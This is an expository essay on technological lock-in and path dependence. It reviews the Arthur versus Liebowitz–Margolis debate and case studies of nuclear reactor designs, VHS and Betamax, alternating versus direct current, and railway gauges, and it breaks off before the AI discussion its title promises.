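# Technological lock-in beyond QWERTY: reactors, video formats, electric current and railway gauges, and their use in arguments about AI

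## How a technology can become locked in, and when that counts as a loss

Lock-in occurs when each user would be worse off leaving the dominant technology than staying with it, even if another technology might have served better. Economists broadly accept that this happens, but they have argued since the 1980s about whether a market of free buyers and sellers can settle on the worse of two technologies and stay there. Governments have a reason to step in before a standard is established if markets often do this, but would do better to leave standards alone if they hardly ever do.

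The debate began with QWERTY, the usual typewriter keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that it had shut out a better layout. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis defended it in 1990, and Puffert's *Path Dependence* recounts how they showed that the tests behind David's claim were dubious. One keyboard whose faults are disputed is weak evidence for a general claim about markets. Both camps have since turned to competition between nuclear reactor designs, video cassette formats, types of electric current and railway track widths. Writers on artificial intelligence now use the same cases.

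### Increasing returns

Many technologies show increasing returns to adoption, which means they become more attractive as more people adopt them. Many other goods, such as hydroelectric power, get costlier to supply as demand grows, because engineers dam the best sites first and each later dam yields less for the money. The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out what happens when two technologies with increasing returns compete, first in the working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). The paper described the two main ways in which adoption can encourage further adoption.

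Adoption can make a technology more attractive in two ways. One is learning-by-using, the improvement in cost or performance that comes from building and operating a technology. In Arthur's example, supersonic aircraft improved once real designs had been flown. The other is the network effect, in which a user's benefit rises with the number of other users of a compatible product, as with a telephone or a language. Network effects benefit even the earliest users, since the first telephone subscriber gains each time somebody else joins, while learning mostly helps later buyers, because earlier ones are stuck with the early model.

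With either source at work, chance can decide which technology wins. Puffert sets out a simple version of Arthur's model with two kinds of buyer. At first, one kind values technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, and the other kind does the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its value by 1. Buyers arrive in random order, and while adoptions of A and B are close in number, each buyer chooses the technology they initially preferred. But once A leads by more than twenty adoptions, even buyers who initially preferred B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on. A different order of arrivals could have led everyone to choose B. This is called path dependence, because the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and preferences.

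Lock-in isn't a loss in that example, though, because the two technologies are symmetrical and neither is better for everyone. Arthur had to use different numbers to show that a market could end up with the worse technology.

### The payoff table

Arthur gave them in his 1989 article "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events". All buyers are now alike. A starts out better but improves slowly, while B starts out worse but improves three times as fast. The first three columns below follow Arthur's figures. The last two add them up, assuming that payoffs rise in steps of ten adopters and that each adopter permanently keeps the payoff available when they chose.

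| Adopters | A pays each | B pays each | Running total, all choose A | Running total, all choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 4 | 100 | 40 |
| 11–20 | 11 | 7 | 210 | 110 |
| 21–30 | 12 | 10 | 330 | 210 |
| 31–40 | 13 | 13 | 460 | 340 |
| 41–50 | 14 | 16 | 600 | 500 |
| 51–60 | 15 | 19 | 750 | 690 |
| 61–70 | 16 | 22 | 910 | 910 |
| 71–80 | 17 | 25 | 1,080 | 1,160 |
| 81–90 | 18 | 28 | 1,260 | 1,440 |
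| 91–100 | 19 | 31 | 1,450 | 1,750 |

The first adopter would get 10 from A and 4 from B, and so chooses A. That raises the return on A and leaves B's unchanged, so the second adopter has even less reason to choose B. B is never adopted, although it would return more than A once somewhat over thirty people had adopted it. After ninety adoptions of A, the next adopter gets 19 from A and still only 4 from B, so a subsidy for B would have to cover a gap of 15. A is chosen whoever comes first, so the outcome doesn't depend on chance.

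The size of the loss depends on which source of increasing returns the numbers represent. If they represent a network effect, everyone ends up with the payoff for the final number of users, and B is the better choice for any market much larger than thirty. If they represent learning, the early adopters of B never recover what they gave up, and the gains of later adopters have to make up for that loss. B's total payoff then catches up with A's only at seventy adopters. A market that will only ever have sixty buyers therefore does better with A, even though each of its last twenty buyers would have got more if everyone had chosen B.

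Liebowitz and Margolis get two figures wrong for this second reading in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, a 1995 article that became the main reply to Arthur. They put the crossover at fifty adopters, but A is still ahead there by 600 to 500. (If payoffs rise smoothly instead of in steps, the totals meet at about sixty.) They also value a market of a hundred adopters at 1,450 under A and 2,090 under B. The total for A is right, but the total for B includes an eleventh group of ten adopters, at 34 each. For a hundred adopters, B is worth 1,750, so its advantage is 300, not 640. Nearly all of that advantage arrives late, and discounting future gains would shrink it further.

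### Foresight and ownership

The correction does not affect the main argument of the 1995 article, which is that the trap requires a rather odd distribution of knowledge. Adopters must see only the payoff to the next adopter. Yet someone must know, or be able to find out, that B is better, because otherwise no one could have chosen differently. That person must also fail to profit from knowing it.

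On the network reading, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that if all the buyers have seen the whole table and expect a hundred adoptions, they will all pick B, since each can work out that the rest will too. This conclusion depends heavily on each buyer being confident that the others will act on the table. If buyers choose at the same moment, or can't be sure that the others have seen the same figures, everyone choosing A is also a stable outcome, because a lone adopter of B gets 4.

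The learning reading raises another difficulty. If only late adopters benefit, sensible buyers will wait, and neither technology will catch on. The 1995 article's answer is that an owner can attract the first adopters. It gives the example of two sites where firms profit from having other firms nearby. Whoever owns the land at the better site can charge the first arrivals low rents and recover the money from the rents that later arrivals will pay. A patent or copyright lets the owner of a technology do the same.

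In Arthur's own example, subsidizing early adopters could pay well. Suppose that B has an owner and A does not. B is worth 4 to each of the first ten adopters and A is worth 10, so B's owner must spend 60 to win them. The next ten, for whom B is worth 7, cost another 30. After that B matches an unused A without a subsidy, and from the thirty-first adopter onward the owner can start to charge for the difference. In a market of a hundred adopters, spending 90 brings back as much as 840. If A has an owner too, the two can bid against each other, with B's owner able to bid up to 1,750 and A's up to 1,450. B's owner could fail to capture about a sixth of the value and still match a rival who captured everything.

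In the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) also object to the pattern in the table. The trap requires the technology that is worse at the start to gain faster from adoption, but they argue that two rival standards would most likely benefit about equally from having more users. This objection is fair for network effects but weaker for learning, because an immature design may well have more room to improve than a mature one.

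These objections do less damage to Arthur's argument than they seem to, because he had openly ruled out most of these escapes himself. In the 1983 paper, each buyer's old machine wears out on a given day, so waiting is impossible. Payoffs depend on past adoptions and never on future ones, and the technologies are free for anyone to use, so nobody can set a price or run a campaign. Arthur said he could relax each of these assumptions, though the analysis would be harder. The objections therefore leave his logic intact but narrow the range of cases it covers. An owner can help a market escape, but some conventions, such as driving on the left, have no owner. Foresight is also scarce where it would be most useful, since, as Puffert points out, suppliers of a new and unproven product may be as mistaken as buyers. An owner who expects B to stay poor will not spend the 90.

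### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of the dispute comes from people using one term for several claims. The 1995 article tries to separate them by sorting path dependence into three degrees. An invented example shows the differences. The dairy farms in a valley buy milking machines with either round or square couplings. Neighbours lend one another parts, so each farmer wants the coupling the others have. The first farmer buys round because the dealer is out of square that week, and the other farmers then buy round too.

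If round and square couplings work equally well, an accidental choice between them is first-degree path dependence. Switching now would be a nuisance, but the choice caused no loss.

Suppose instead that after ten years the round couplings begin to crack in hard winters, and that replacing them all would cost more than it saves. The valley would have been richer with square couplings. This is second-degree path dependence, a loss that nobody could have foreseen when the farmers made their choice. Liebowitz and Margolis do not count it as inefficiency in any useful sense, because no one could have chosen better with what was known at the time.

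The valley's lock-in would be third-degree if the maker's winter trials had been in the dealer's drawer from the beginning, and the farmers could have read them and agreed on square in one evening's meeting, but nobody called it. The loss would then have been known and avoidable. The valley would also qualify if the farmers could still gain by switching today, with new couplings costing each farm 100 and saving it 300, and every farmer knew this but was waiting for the others to go first.

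Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third degree of path dependence conflicts with the expectation that markets find efficient outcomes. They complain that writers establish the first degree, which hardly anyone would deny, and then assume the third. In 1995 they knew of no convincing case of the third degree in a market.

Their opponents answer that this was never the main point. David argues in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Puffert adds that the cases cited by proponents of path dependence typically involve imperfect foresight, which would place many of them in the second degree, and that the three degrees leave out which firm collects the profits, which people also care about. Both replies are reasonable, but they concede a lot, because a loss that nobody could have avoided is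 a weak argument for intervention.

### Who has to prove what

The third degree covers only "remediable" inefficiencies, which some feasible arrangement could remove, or could have removed, at a cost below the gain. Liebowitz and Margolis take the term from the economist Oliver Williamson. Under this standard, a critic of the market must name the arrangement that would have led to a better outcome and show that it was worth its full cost, including administration. In the valley, the critic would have to produce the trial results and the cost of the meeting, not just show that square couplings last longer.

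The rule is attractive because almost any outcome looks poor beside an ideal that costs nothing to reach. But it can also be used to deny that any loss occurred. On this reasoning, somebody could profit by bringing about an arrangement that everyone knows is better, so if nobody has done so, the costs must have been higher than they looked and the outcome was efficient. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin 2001), a review largely on the side of Liebowitz and Margolis, concedes that a third-degree loss begins to look like "something of a paradox". It attributes to several economists, including David and Puffert, the complaint that such reasoning ends by declaring whatever exists to be efficient. The 1995 article comes close to this when it concludes that if nobody coordinated the buyers of video recorders only because coordination costs too much, then switching was not worth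 it.

Liebowitz and Margolis deny that their argument implies the world is optimal, and say they have only moved the burden of proof. Whether this defence holds depends on how the costs are estimated. If we infer the cost of the farmers' meeting from the fact that they never met, the claim can't be tested. But we could test it by finding out what a similar meeting cost in the next valley, and might discover that the farmers did make an avoidable mistake. The legal scholar Mark Roe's rival classification, summarised in the encyclopedia entry, avoids the problem in another way. Its strongest category is a path that is highly inefficient but that we can't correct, so a loss still counts as a loss even when there is no remedy.

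Evidence about how good the losing technology would have become is hardest to find where learning-by-using matters most, because that technology never got the years of operation that might have improved it. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of the electric car. If manufacturers had built electric cars since 1900, batteries might be far better than they are, but no fact about actual batteries can confirm or refute that. They call such claims "hypothetical path dependence" and set them aside as unprovable. The same ignorance also weakens any claim that the winner was the better technology, and the economist Robin Cowan starts from it in his model of choice between technologies of unknown merit.

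## The argument that an inferior nuclear reactor won

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that this design dominates largely because the US Navy adopted it early for submarines and spent heavily on developing it. Light water therefore had a long head start when a market for civilian reactors appeared, and it was entrenched by the time its rivals were ready. Cowan also reported that experts thought light water inferior to other designs. He defines the "superior" technology as the one that would bring the greatest net benefit if it were the one to survive. This definition is demanding because it requires knowing how the losing designs would have turned out.

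### Three kinds of reactor

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons that split more atoms, but they do this well only if a material called a moderator slows them down first. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam. The choice of moderator largely determines which fuel the reactor can use. Only a small part of natural uranium splits readily, so a reactor fueled with natural uranium needs a moderator that absorbs few neutrons.

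Ordinary water is cheap and familiar, but it absorbs neutrons, so light water reactors need enriched uranium, which contains more of the isotope that splits readily. In the pressurized version, the water stays liquid and passes its heat to a second loop, while in the boiling version it turns to steam inside the core.

Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and makes up about one part in 5,000 of natural water. It absorbs fewer neutrons than ordinary water, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium, but separating it takes a lot of electricity. Canada built its nuclear industry on heavy-water reactors, which it called Candu.

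In a gas graphite reactor, graphite slows the neutrons and carbon dioxide carries off the heat. Britain and France built the early ones, which ran on natural uranium.

### A slot machine with several arms

Cowan treats the choice among these designs as a "multi-armed bandit", a problem in probability theory about a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different rates. The player doesn't know the rates and wants to win as much as possible over time. With each pull, the player wins something now and also learns about that arm. In the reactor case, a pull also improves the arm, because a design gets better with use ("learning-by-using").

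A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how a good design can drop out. Utilities know that a light water plant is worth 6. Gas graphite is equally likely to be a good design worth 10 or a poor one worth 4, so it is worth 7 on average and somebody tries it. The first plant disappoints 30% of the time if the design is good and 80% of the time if it is poor. If it does disappoint, the chance that the design is good falls from 50% to 27%, and its expected worth falls to about 5.6, below that of light water. Later utilities therefore buy light water, which gets a little better with each order, while nobody learns anything more about gas graphite. A good gas graphite design has a 30% chance of being abandoned this way.

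No utility in this example makes a mistake. A second gas graphite plant would leave its buyer about 0.4 worse off on average. A planner choosing for the whole industry might still build it, because there is a 27% chance of finding a design worth 4 more on every later plant. In discussing a version of the model that Cowan published in 1991, Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this kind of failure is remediable in principle, since a planner would count the benefit of experiments to later buyers.

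Engineers at the time knew that an early failure could hold back a technology. Cowan quotes a warning that Christopher Hinton, who led the construction of Britain's first reactors, gave to a United Nations conference in the 1950s. Hinton's example was Richard Trevithick's high-pressure steam engine, whose boiler blew up and killed eight men. He thought the accident had set back the steam engine by a great many years.

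### From submarines to power stations

After the Second World War, the US Navy wanted submarines that could stay under water without drawing in air for a diesel engine. It worked on snorkels, diesels that reused their own exhaust, and reactors. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the reactor work, commissioned studies of more than one design and chose light water before the other studies were complete. A submarine needs a compact and reliable reactor, and the price of its electricity hardly matters. The navy tried a sodium-cooled reactor in one submarine, USS Seawolf. John Lindberg, writing in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, says that this reactor had superior characteristics but was less reliable than pressurized-water reactors.

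The United States then hurried to develop civilian nuclear power, because officials did not want the Soviet Union, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, to be first with nuclear electricity. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that then ran nuclear research, wanted to do more work before building a power station, but lost the argument. Rickover had been developing a light water reactor for an aircraft carrier. When that project came under threat, he proposed a land-based plant to keep the work going. This became Shippingport, in Pennsylvania, which started up in 1957. By the end of 1960 the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Its two main contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, had by then finished or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

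US subsidies then helped spread light water reactors abroad. France had hoped that Euratom, the European atomic energy community, would spread gas graphite reactors across the continent, but the US government offered Euratom's members subsidies only for reactor types tested in the United States. Cowan points out that European interest then persuaded American utilities that light water must be good, and the rush of American orders persuaded the Europeans to keep buying it. Confidence in light water grew on both sides with very little new operating experience to support it.

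The rush began in 1963, when General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek station in New Jersey on a turnkey contract, meaning it fixed the price in advance and paid for any overrun. It promised power at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the costs the AEC had quoted a year earlier. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, counts 13 turnkey plants, or 14 including one whose price was capped instead of fixed. Both firms lost heavily on them. But the low prices convinced utilities that the technology was mature, and in the year and a half after the offers ended, utilities ordered another 44 plants without protection against overruns.

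Buyers relied mostly on the manufacturers' promises. In 1968 the largest light water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926.

The European countries with their own reactor designs turned to light water one after another. France abandoned gas graphite for it in 1969. Britain held out longer. In 1965 it chose a second generation of gas reactors, the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), but construction went badly. In 1974 Britain switched to a heavy water design of its own, then dropped that too and decided to try pressurized light water.

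### How strong is the evidence that light water was worse?

Cowan collected the cost estimates that engineers made before anyone had run a commercial plant. All figures are in mills per kilowatt-hour.

| Estimate | Light water | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Industry studies, 1951–53 | 6.4 (boiling), 6.8 (pressurized) | 6.5 (fast breeder), 10.3 (sodium graphite) |
| J. A. Lane, from 1955 conference data | at least 14.7 | 4.7 (gas graphite) |
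| Project Size-Up, 1957, for Britain | 13.1 | 8.0 (gas graphite) |
| Project Size-Up, 1957, for the US | 19.6 | 17.9 (gas graphite) |

Gas graphite is cheaper than light water in every estimate that compares the two, and on Lane's figures it costs less than a third as much. But in Project Size-Up the margin is 39% for Britain and only 9% for the United States, so much of the advantage depended on where the plant was built. Cowan adds in light water's defence that the light-water estimates assumed rather small plants, at a time when engineers expected larger ones to be cheaper.

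The industry studies suggest the opposite, with boiling water reactors cheapest, but their four prices don't include gas graphite or heavy water. Theodore Stern, who summarised the studies in 1954, warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty. His warning applies to the whole table, because the estimates for light water alone range threefold, from 6.4 to 19.6, which makes them poor evidence for ranking it against other technologies.

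Operating records are better evidence, and Cowan had data on load factors, which give a plant's output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Up to 1987, heavy water reactors averaged 73% and light water reactors 63%, though he noted that the comparison ignores differences in regulation. If each country counts once, instead of each reactor, light water does much better because of Belgium and Sweden, but its average is still lower than heavy water's. Heavy water reactors also have an advantage on this measure because operators can refuel them without shutting them down, and a high load factor doesn't by itself make a plant cheap.

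Britain's AGRs complicate the arguments on both sides. Their troubled construction suggests that gas graphite was not a clearly better technology that the market had overlooked. Yet Cowan says that they had been more reliable than other types since the mid-1980s. A poor start followed by a good record, after the country had already decided to change course, is what the bandit model would lead us to expect. But good performance in the 1980s did not make up for the overruns of the 1970s, and a full comparison would have to include both.

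American reactor trials provide the main evidence against Cowan. The AEC built or supported a wide range of experimental and demonstration reactors, and Gillespie and colleagues conclude that light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable. A sodium graphite plant at Hallam, Nebraska, and an organic-cooled one at Piqua, Ohio, failed, and the Fermi breeder near Detroit never entered commercial operation. On this account, utilities bought light-water reactors because the alternatives had done worse in trials.

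That is a fair reply to the claim that the rivals never got a chance in America, but a weaker reply to Cowan, because none of those three plants was a heavy water or gas graphite reactor. In the same study's list of experimental power reactors, light water first appears in 1953 and heavy water in 1960, while carbon dioxide with graphite does not appear. The AEC was also more forgiving of some failures than of others. Pathfinder, a boiling water plant with an added stage for superheating steam, never entered commercial operation either, but by then there were enough other boiling water reactors for the type to survive its failure.

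### How much did builders learn?

The lock-in argument depends on light-water reactors having improved with use. Cowan cites estimates by W. E. Mooz (1978) and Martin Zimmerman (1982) of learning in plant construction. Zimmerman found that completing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing a second cut it by a further 4%. A combined saving of roughly 16% could have decided a close contest such as Project Size-Up's American comparison, but it would have closed little of the gap in Lane's figures.

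Actual construction costs rose. Gillespie and colleagues describe a "reverse learning curve", in which American plants completed after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as earlier ones. They blame longer construction times, to which new safety rules and larger, more complex designs probably contributed. About half the utilities that bought reactors bought only one, so they couldn't apply what they had learned to a second plant. Zimmerman's result can still hold, since costs might have risen faster without any learning. But it's hard to argue that light water won because construction costs fell. Its early lead in engineering work and the confidence that orders gave other buyers explain more of its success.

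### Did a market make the choice?

Cowan concedes that he cannot prove light water reactors inferior. Liebowitz and Margolis set aside all such claims about undeveloped technologies as unprovable, and add that a technology's superiority can't be defined apart from the trials it has had. By that standard, nobody can apply Cowan's definition, because doing so would require the record of a world in which utilities bought several hundred gas graphite plants.

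A narrower question, which does not require that record, is whether another round of trials was worth its cost given what people knew at the time. We could in principle estimate what a few years' delay would have cost in 1963 and compare it with the chance of finding a better reactor for the hundreds of plants to come. Cowan's evidence bears more directly on this question than on whether the chosen reactor was inferior, because it shows that buyers committed to plants several times larger than any with an operating record. But he did not make that comparison, and without it the case for a remediable loss is incomplete.

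Even a proven loss would be difficult to blame on the market. The disputed theory is about voluntary choices by buyers and sellers, but the US Navy picked this design and the government paid for much of its development. A 1946 federal law gave the AEC sole control of fissile material. From 1954 to 1972 the agency spent about $12.7 billion, in 2010 dollars, on research into civilian power reactors. General Electric and Westinghouse told Congress they were unwilling to sell commercial reactors unless it protected them from liability for accidents. The AEC was already the kind of planner that is supposed to correct the bandit problem, but it was overruled when it asked for more research before Shippingport.

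The rival designs were not products of a market either. In *Political Designs* (2019), the historian Gabrielle Hecht traces how France came to choose gas graphite reactors in 1951. Enriched uranium was not for sale anywhere, which ruled out light water reactors. Natural uranium reactors could also make plutonium for weapons, and the French atomic energy commission set itself a target of 15 kilograms of plutonium within five years, although no government had decided to build a bomb. Physicists preferred heavy water as the moderator. The official reasons for choosing graphite were that France already manufactured it and that a heavy water plant would be complicated and expensive. An engineer who worked on the early designs gave Hecht another reason: many of the people with heavy water experience were Communists, and graphite made it easier to keep them out.

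Politics also shaped the design of individual reactors. The commission's G2 reactor had a costly machine for changing fuel while the reactor ran, because fuel left inside for more than about 250 days would yield poorer plutonium for bombs. Removing the fuel this early wasted much of its energy, and G2 produced 25 megawatts of electricity at best. The national electricity company, Électricité de France, wanted cheap power from its own first reactor, EDF1. It burned the fuel for longer, changed it only during shutdowns, and moved the heat exchangers next to the core. Both were gas graphite reactors, so a single cost figure for the type leaves out considerable differences between designs. Some of the company's engineers were looking forward to enriched fuel well before the switch of 1969.

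Private decisions did matter once the turnkey contracts began. General Electric and Westinghouse subsidized their early adopters, as Liebowitz and Margolis expect the owner of a better technology to do, but the owner of an inferior one has the same reason to do so if it expects a profit. Both firms drew on years of government-funded experience when they bid, and no seller of gas-graphite reactors made American utilities a comparable offer. The reactor case is therefore weak evidence that markets left alone lead to bad choices, and better evidence that they can reinforce a choice a government has already made.

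### The record since 1990

Light water reactors have pulled further ahead. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's annual survey, *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025), they made up 351 of the 417 reactors operating at the end of 2024 and about 90% of their capacity. There were also 45 heavy water reactors and nine gas-cooled ones. Eight of the nine are in Britain, which has only one operating light water reactor despite its change of policy.

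Heavy water reactors once had better load factors than light water reactors, but they no longer clearly do. The IAEA reports that boiling and pressurized water reactors performed best over the past decade, with median load factors of 90.4% and 83.7%. Whatever happened to construction costs, operators got better at running existing plants. Average load factors for all reactors have risen in every decade since the 1970s, according to *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), a review by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

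These figures, however, are an unreliable guide to the merits of the designs. Dividing each country's 2024 output by its capacity, both from the IAEA's tables, gives about 92% for the United States, where every reactor is light water, and about 68% for Canada, where every reactor is heavy water. But France, which has only light water reactors, is also at about 68%, and Romania's two heavy water reactors reach 88%. French operators reduce their reactors' output when demand is low, and the Canadian figure includes units out of service for refurbishment. Such differences can easily exceed the ten-point gap between the two types in Cowan's data.

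Regulation may now do more than cost to keep light-water reactors dominant. Lindberg argues that safety rules developed around light water, so developers of other designs must persuade regulators to adapt them, which is hardest in countries that follow the prescriptive American model. He also doubts that a loss of public confidence in light water would help the alternatives, because the public would probably give up on nuclear power altogether. He thinks new designs have a better chance if they start in niches such as industrial heat or waste management.

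Other reactor designs are still being built. Of the ten most recent construction starts in the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database*, which run to November 2026, eight are light water reactors. The other two are a heavy water plant in India and a 600-megawatt gas-cooled reactor at Xuwei in China, four times the size of the one China already operates.

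## Video formats, electric current and railway gauges: do bad standards persist?

Light water reactors owed much of their lead to the US government, so their success is weak evidence of what buyers and sellers would have chosen on their own. The contest between the video cassette formats Betamax and VHS is a better test. In 1976 Japan's trade ministry tried to get the manufacturers to agree on one format and favoured Betamax, which was already on sale. The companies couldn't agree, and most buyers ended up with VHS.

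### VHS and Betamax

In a 1990 article for *Scientific American*, Arthur used the video recorder as a simple example of increasing returns. He wrote that VHS and Betamax appeared at about the same time and price, and so began with roughly equal market shares. Luck and the companies' manoeuvres then shifted those shares back and forth until VHS got far enough ahead to take almost the whole market. If Betamax was technically superior, as some people claimed, the market had not produced the best outcome.

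Liebowitz and Margolis dispute nearly all of this. Sony launched Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself until RCA began selling VHS machines there in the summer of 1977. The two formats were technically very similar, because Sony had shared its designs with the Victor Company of Japan (JVC), which developed VHS, and with JVC's parent company, Matsushita. The main difference was the size of the cassette. Sony wanted one as small as a paperback, which at first could record for only an hour. JVC wanted two hours, enough for a film, and used a larger cassette. Running the tape more slowly increases the playing time but makes the picture worse, so the larger cassette allowed a better combination of playing time and picture quality.

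Sony soon reached two hours as well. But RCA wanted a machine that could record a whole football game, and Matsushita had a working four-hour model within about two months. VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months of RCA's launch, and by mid-1979 it was ahead by more than two to one.

There is little evidence that buyers gave up a better picture to get the extra hours of recording. Liebowitz and Margolis quote Bruce Klopfenstein, who studied the home video market and in 1989 summarized four reviews in *Consumer Reports*. The reviewers preferred the VHS picture in two reviews and the Betamax picture in one, and found no difference in the other. In *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992) think that VHS pictures were no better than Betamax's, and possibly worse, but that neither format had a lasting advantage.

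They also explain the victory of VHS differently, arguing that its backers were better at recruiting other companies. Sony had begun preparing its factory before it showed Betamax to possible partners in 1974, so it could not easily change the design to suit them. When Hitachi asked for a licence in July 1975, Sony refused because it was still revising the machine. Sony was also reluctant to build recorders for other companies to sell under their own names. JVC was happy to do so, and it let its partners help improve the design. By early 1977 JVC was supplying machines to Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi, and it then signed up almost every European brand that was not committed to Philips's rival format. Matsushita provided the factories, which in 1978 could make 100,000 recorders a month, compared with 65,000 for all the Betamax manufacturers together.

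Cusumano and colleagues give these figures for annual production:

| Year | Betamax (thousands) | VHS (thousands) | Betamax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 175 | 110 | 61% |
| 1977 | 424 | 339 | 56% |
| 1978 | 594 | 878 | 40% |
| 1979 | 851 | 1,336 | 39% |
| 1981 | 3,020 | 6,478 | 32% |
| 1983 | 4,572 | 13,645 | 25% |
| 1984 | 6,042 | 23,464 | 20% |
| 1985 | 3,387 | 40,977 | 8% |
| 1986 | 1,106 | 29,553 | 4% |

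Arthur was wrong about the equal start, since Betamax began ahead. But Liebowitz and Margolis call the market's response to recording time "decisive and immediate", and the table shows a slower decline in Betamax's share. Betamax still had 39% of production in 1979, and its output grew every year until 1984. They also put its world share in 1983 at 12%, less than half the figure in the table. Recording time can't explain the whole decline either. From March to August 1979, Sony's longest-playing machine ran for four and a half hours and Matsushita's for four, yet Betamax kept losing share.

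Liebowitz and Margolis take the VHS comeback as a sign that markets can leave a path once something better appears. But Betamax's lead was tiny. By the end of 1977 manufacturers had made about 1.07 million machines in the two formats, less than half of 1% of what they would make by the end of 1988. The network effect was also weak. In the late 1970s three-quarters of American owners bought no pre-recorded tapes. Many used their machines to record broadcasts, and a neighbour's format hardly matters for that.

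The network effect became much stronger when tape rental took off in the 1980s. Shops stocked mostly VHS tapes, so new buyers chose VHS machines, and shops stocked more VHS tapes in response. Betamax's share fell from 20% to 4% in two years. Cusumano and colleagues think that VHS would probably have won even without the rental boom, but that Betamax might have survived as a second format.

Increasing returns therefore helped eliminate Betamax, but nobody has shown that viewers lost much as a result. The history also supports the argument that owners will invest to establish their technology, but it gives less support to the idea that the owner of the better technology will win. RCA cared about recording time, which viewers valued, but Hitachi needed a supplier, and JVC's willingness to be one did not benefit viewers. JVC could have used the same methods to promote a somewhat worse format.

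### Electric current

In 1882, Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station began supplying lower Manhattan with direct current, which flows in one direction. According to the essay *Would Thomas Edison Recognize Today's Grid?*, he had to provide a whole network to make electric light useful, including generators, wires, technical standards and customers. The main weakness of his system was that it could not carry power far.

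The power a wire delivers equals the voltage times the current, but the power it loses as heat rises with the square of the current. Delivering 100 kilowatts takes 1,000 amps at 100 volts but only 50 amps at 2,000 volts, which cuts the heat loss in the same wire by a factor of 400. But lamps needed about 110 volts, and engineers in the 1880s had no cheap way to change the voltage of direct current. Edison therefore had to send out power at roughly the voltage his customers used, from power stations within a mile or so of them. That was practical in a crowded city but not in scattered suburbs, or where the cheapest power came from a distant waterfall.

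Alternating current reverses direction many times a second, so a transformer can change its voltage. A transformer has two coils of wire around an iron core. The changing current in the first coil produces a voltage in the second, and if the second coil has twenty times as many turns, its voltage is twenty times as high. A steady current in the first coil produces no voltage in the second. Companies such as Westinghouse could therefore generate alternating current far away, raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again near the customer.

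Direct current was still useful because it ran the best motors of the 1880s and could charge batteries, and companies had already laid cables for it under city centres. The rotary converter, a spinning machine that turned alternating current into direct current, let them keep using those cables. It is the main example in David and Bunn's *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (1991), the French version of a 1988 article. They call it a gateway technology, a device that lets incompatible systems work together, and study how it helped alternating current spread and displace direct current in the United States between 1890 and 1910.

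The converter produced direct current, yet it helped alternating current take over by letting a company switch without scrapping its network. The company could close its small city generators, buy power from a large station outside town and convert it at the old site. Customers kept their motors, and the company no longer had much reason to build another direct current power station. The old equipment could then wear out gradually. New York's utility supplied direct current to a few remaining customers until 2007.

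Alternating current was a reasonable choice in 1900, because nothing else could carry power cheaply over long distances. Electronic converters can now produce direct current at very high voltages, and on a long enough line it loses less power than alternating current and needs fewer wires. The converter stations at each end are expensive, so direct current usually saves money only on overhead lines of several hundred kilometres or more, or on much shorter undersea cables. Engineers are also reconsidering it for AI data centres. Utilities can add direct current lines without replacing the alternating current grid, so the old standard does little to prevent the use of direct current where it works better.

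Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, argues that lock-in should be rare because firms have good reason to sell converters and make their products work together whenever it is worth the cost. He also argues that network effects are confined to information and communications technology and some electronics. Railways are a clear counterexample, because a railway gains when its neighbours use tracks of the same width. Railways also had gateway technologies, but these were slow and expensive.

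### Railway gauges

Railway gauge, the distance between the two rails, can cause two kinds of loss. All railways may use the same gauge when another would have been better. Or they may use several gauges, each good enough by itself, which prevents trains from running between lines with different gauges.

The most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, began in the coal mines near Newcastle. George Stephenson built his early locomotives for mining lines there with a gauge of 4 feet 8 inches, and later added half an inch to give the wheels more room. He used the wider gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for later lines. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert (2001), in *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks*, traces how Stephenson's gauge spread. Stephenson's pupils used it on other lines, engineers abroad copied British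 practice or bought British locomotives, and new railways matched the ones they joined. By 2000, about 58% of the world's railways used this gauge.

According to Puffert, most railway engineers think a somewhat wider track would be better for most purposes but do not think the loss is great. The president of the Burlington Northern Railroad wrote in 1978 that, if railways were starting again, the rails would probably be put at least six feet apart. Another expert thought the usual gauge was close to the best for general service. Stephenson could hardly have known what later trains would need, and Puffert does not argue that he chose wrongly. Any loss from a poor common gauge is therefore small and belongs in the second degree.

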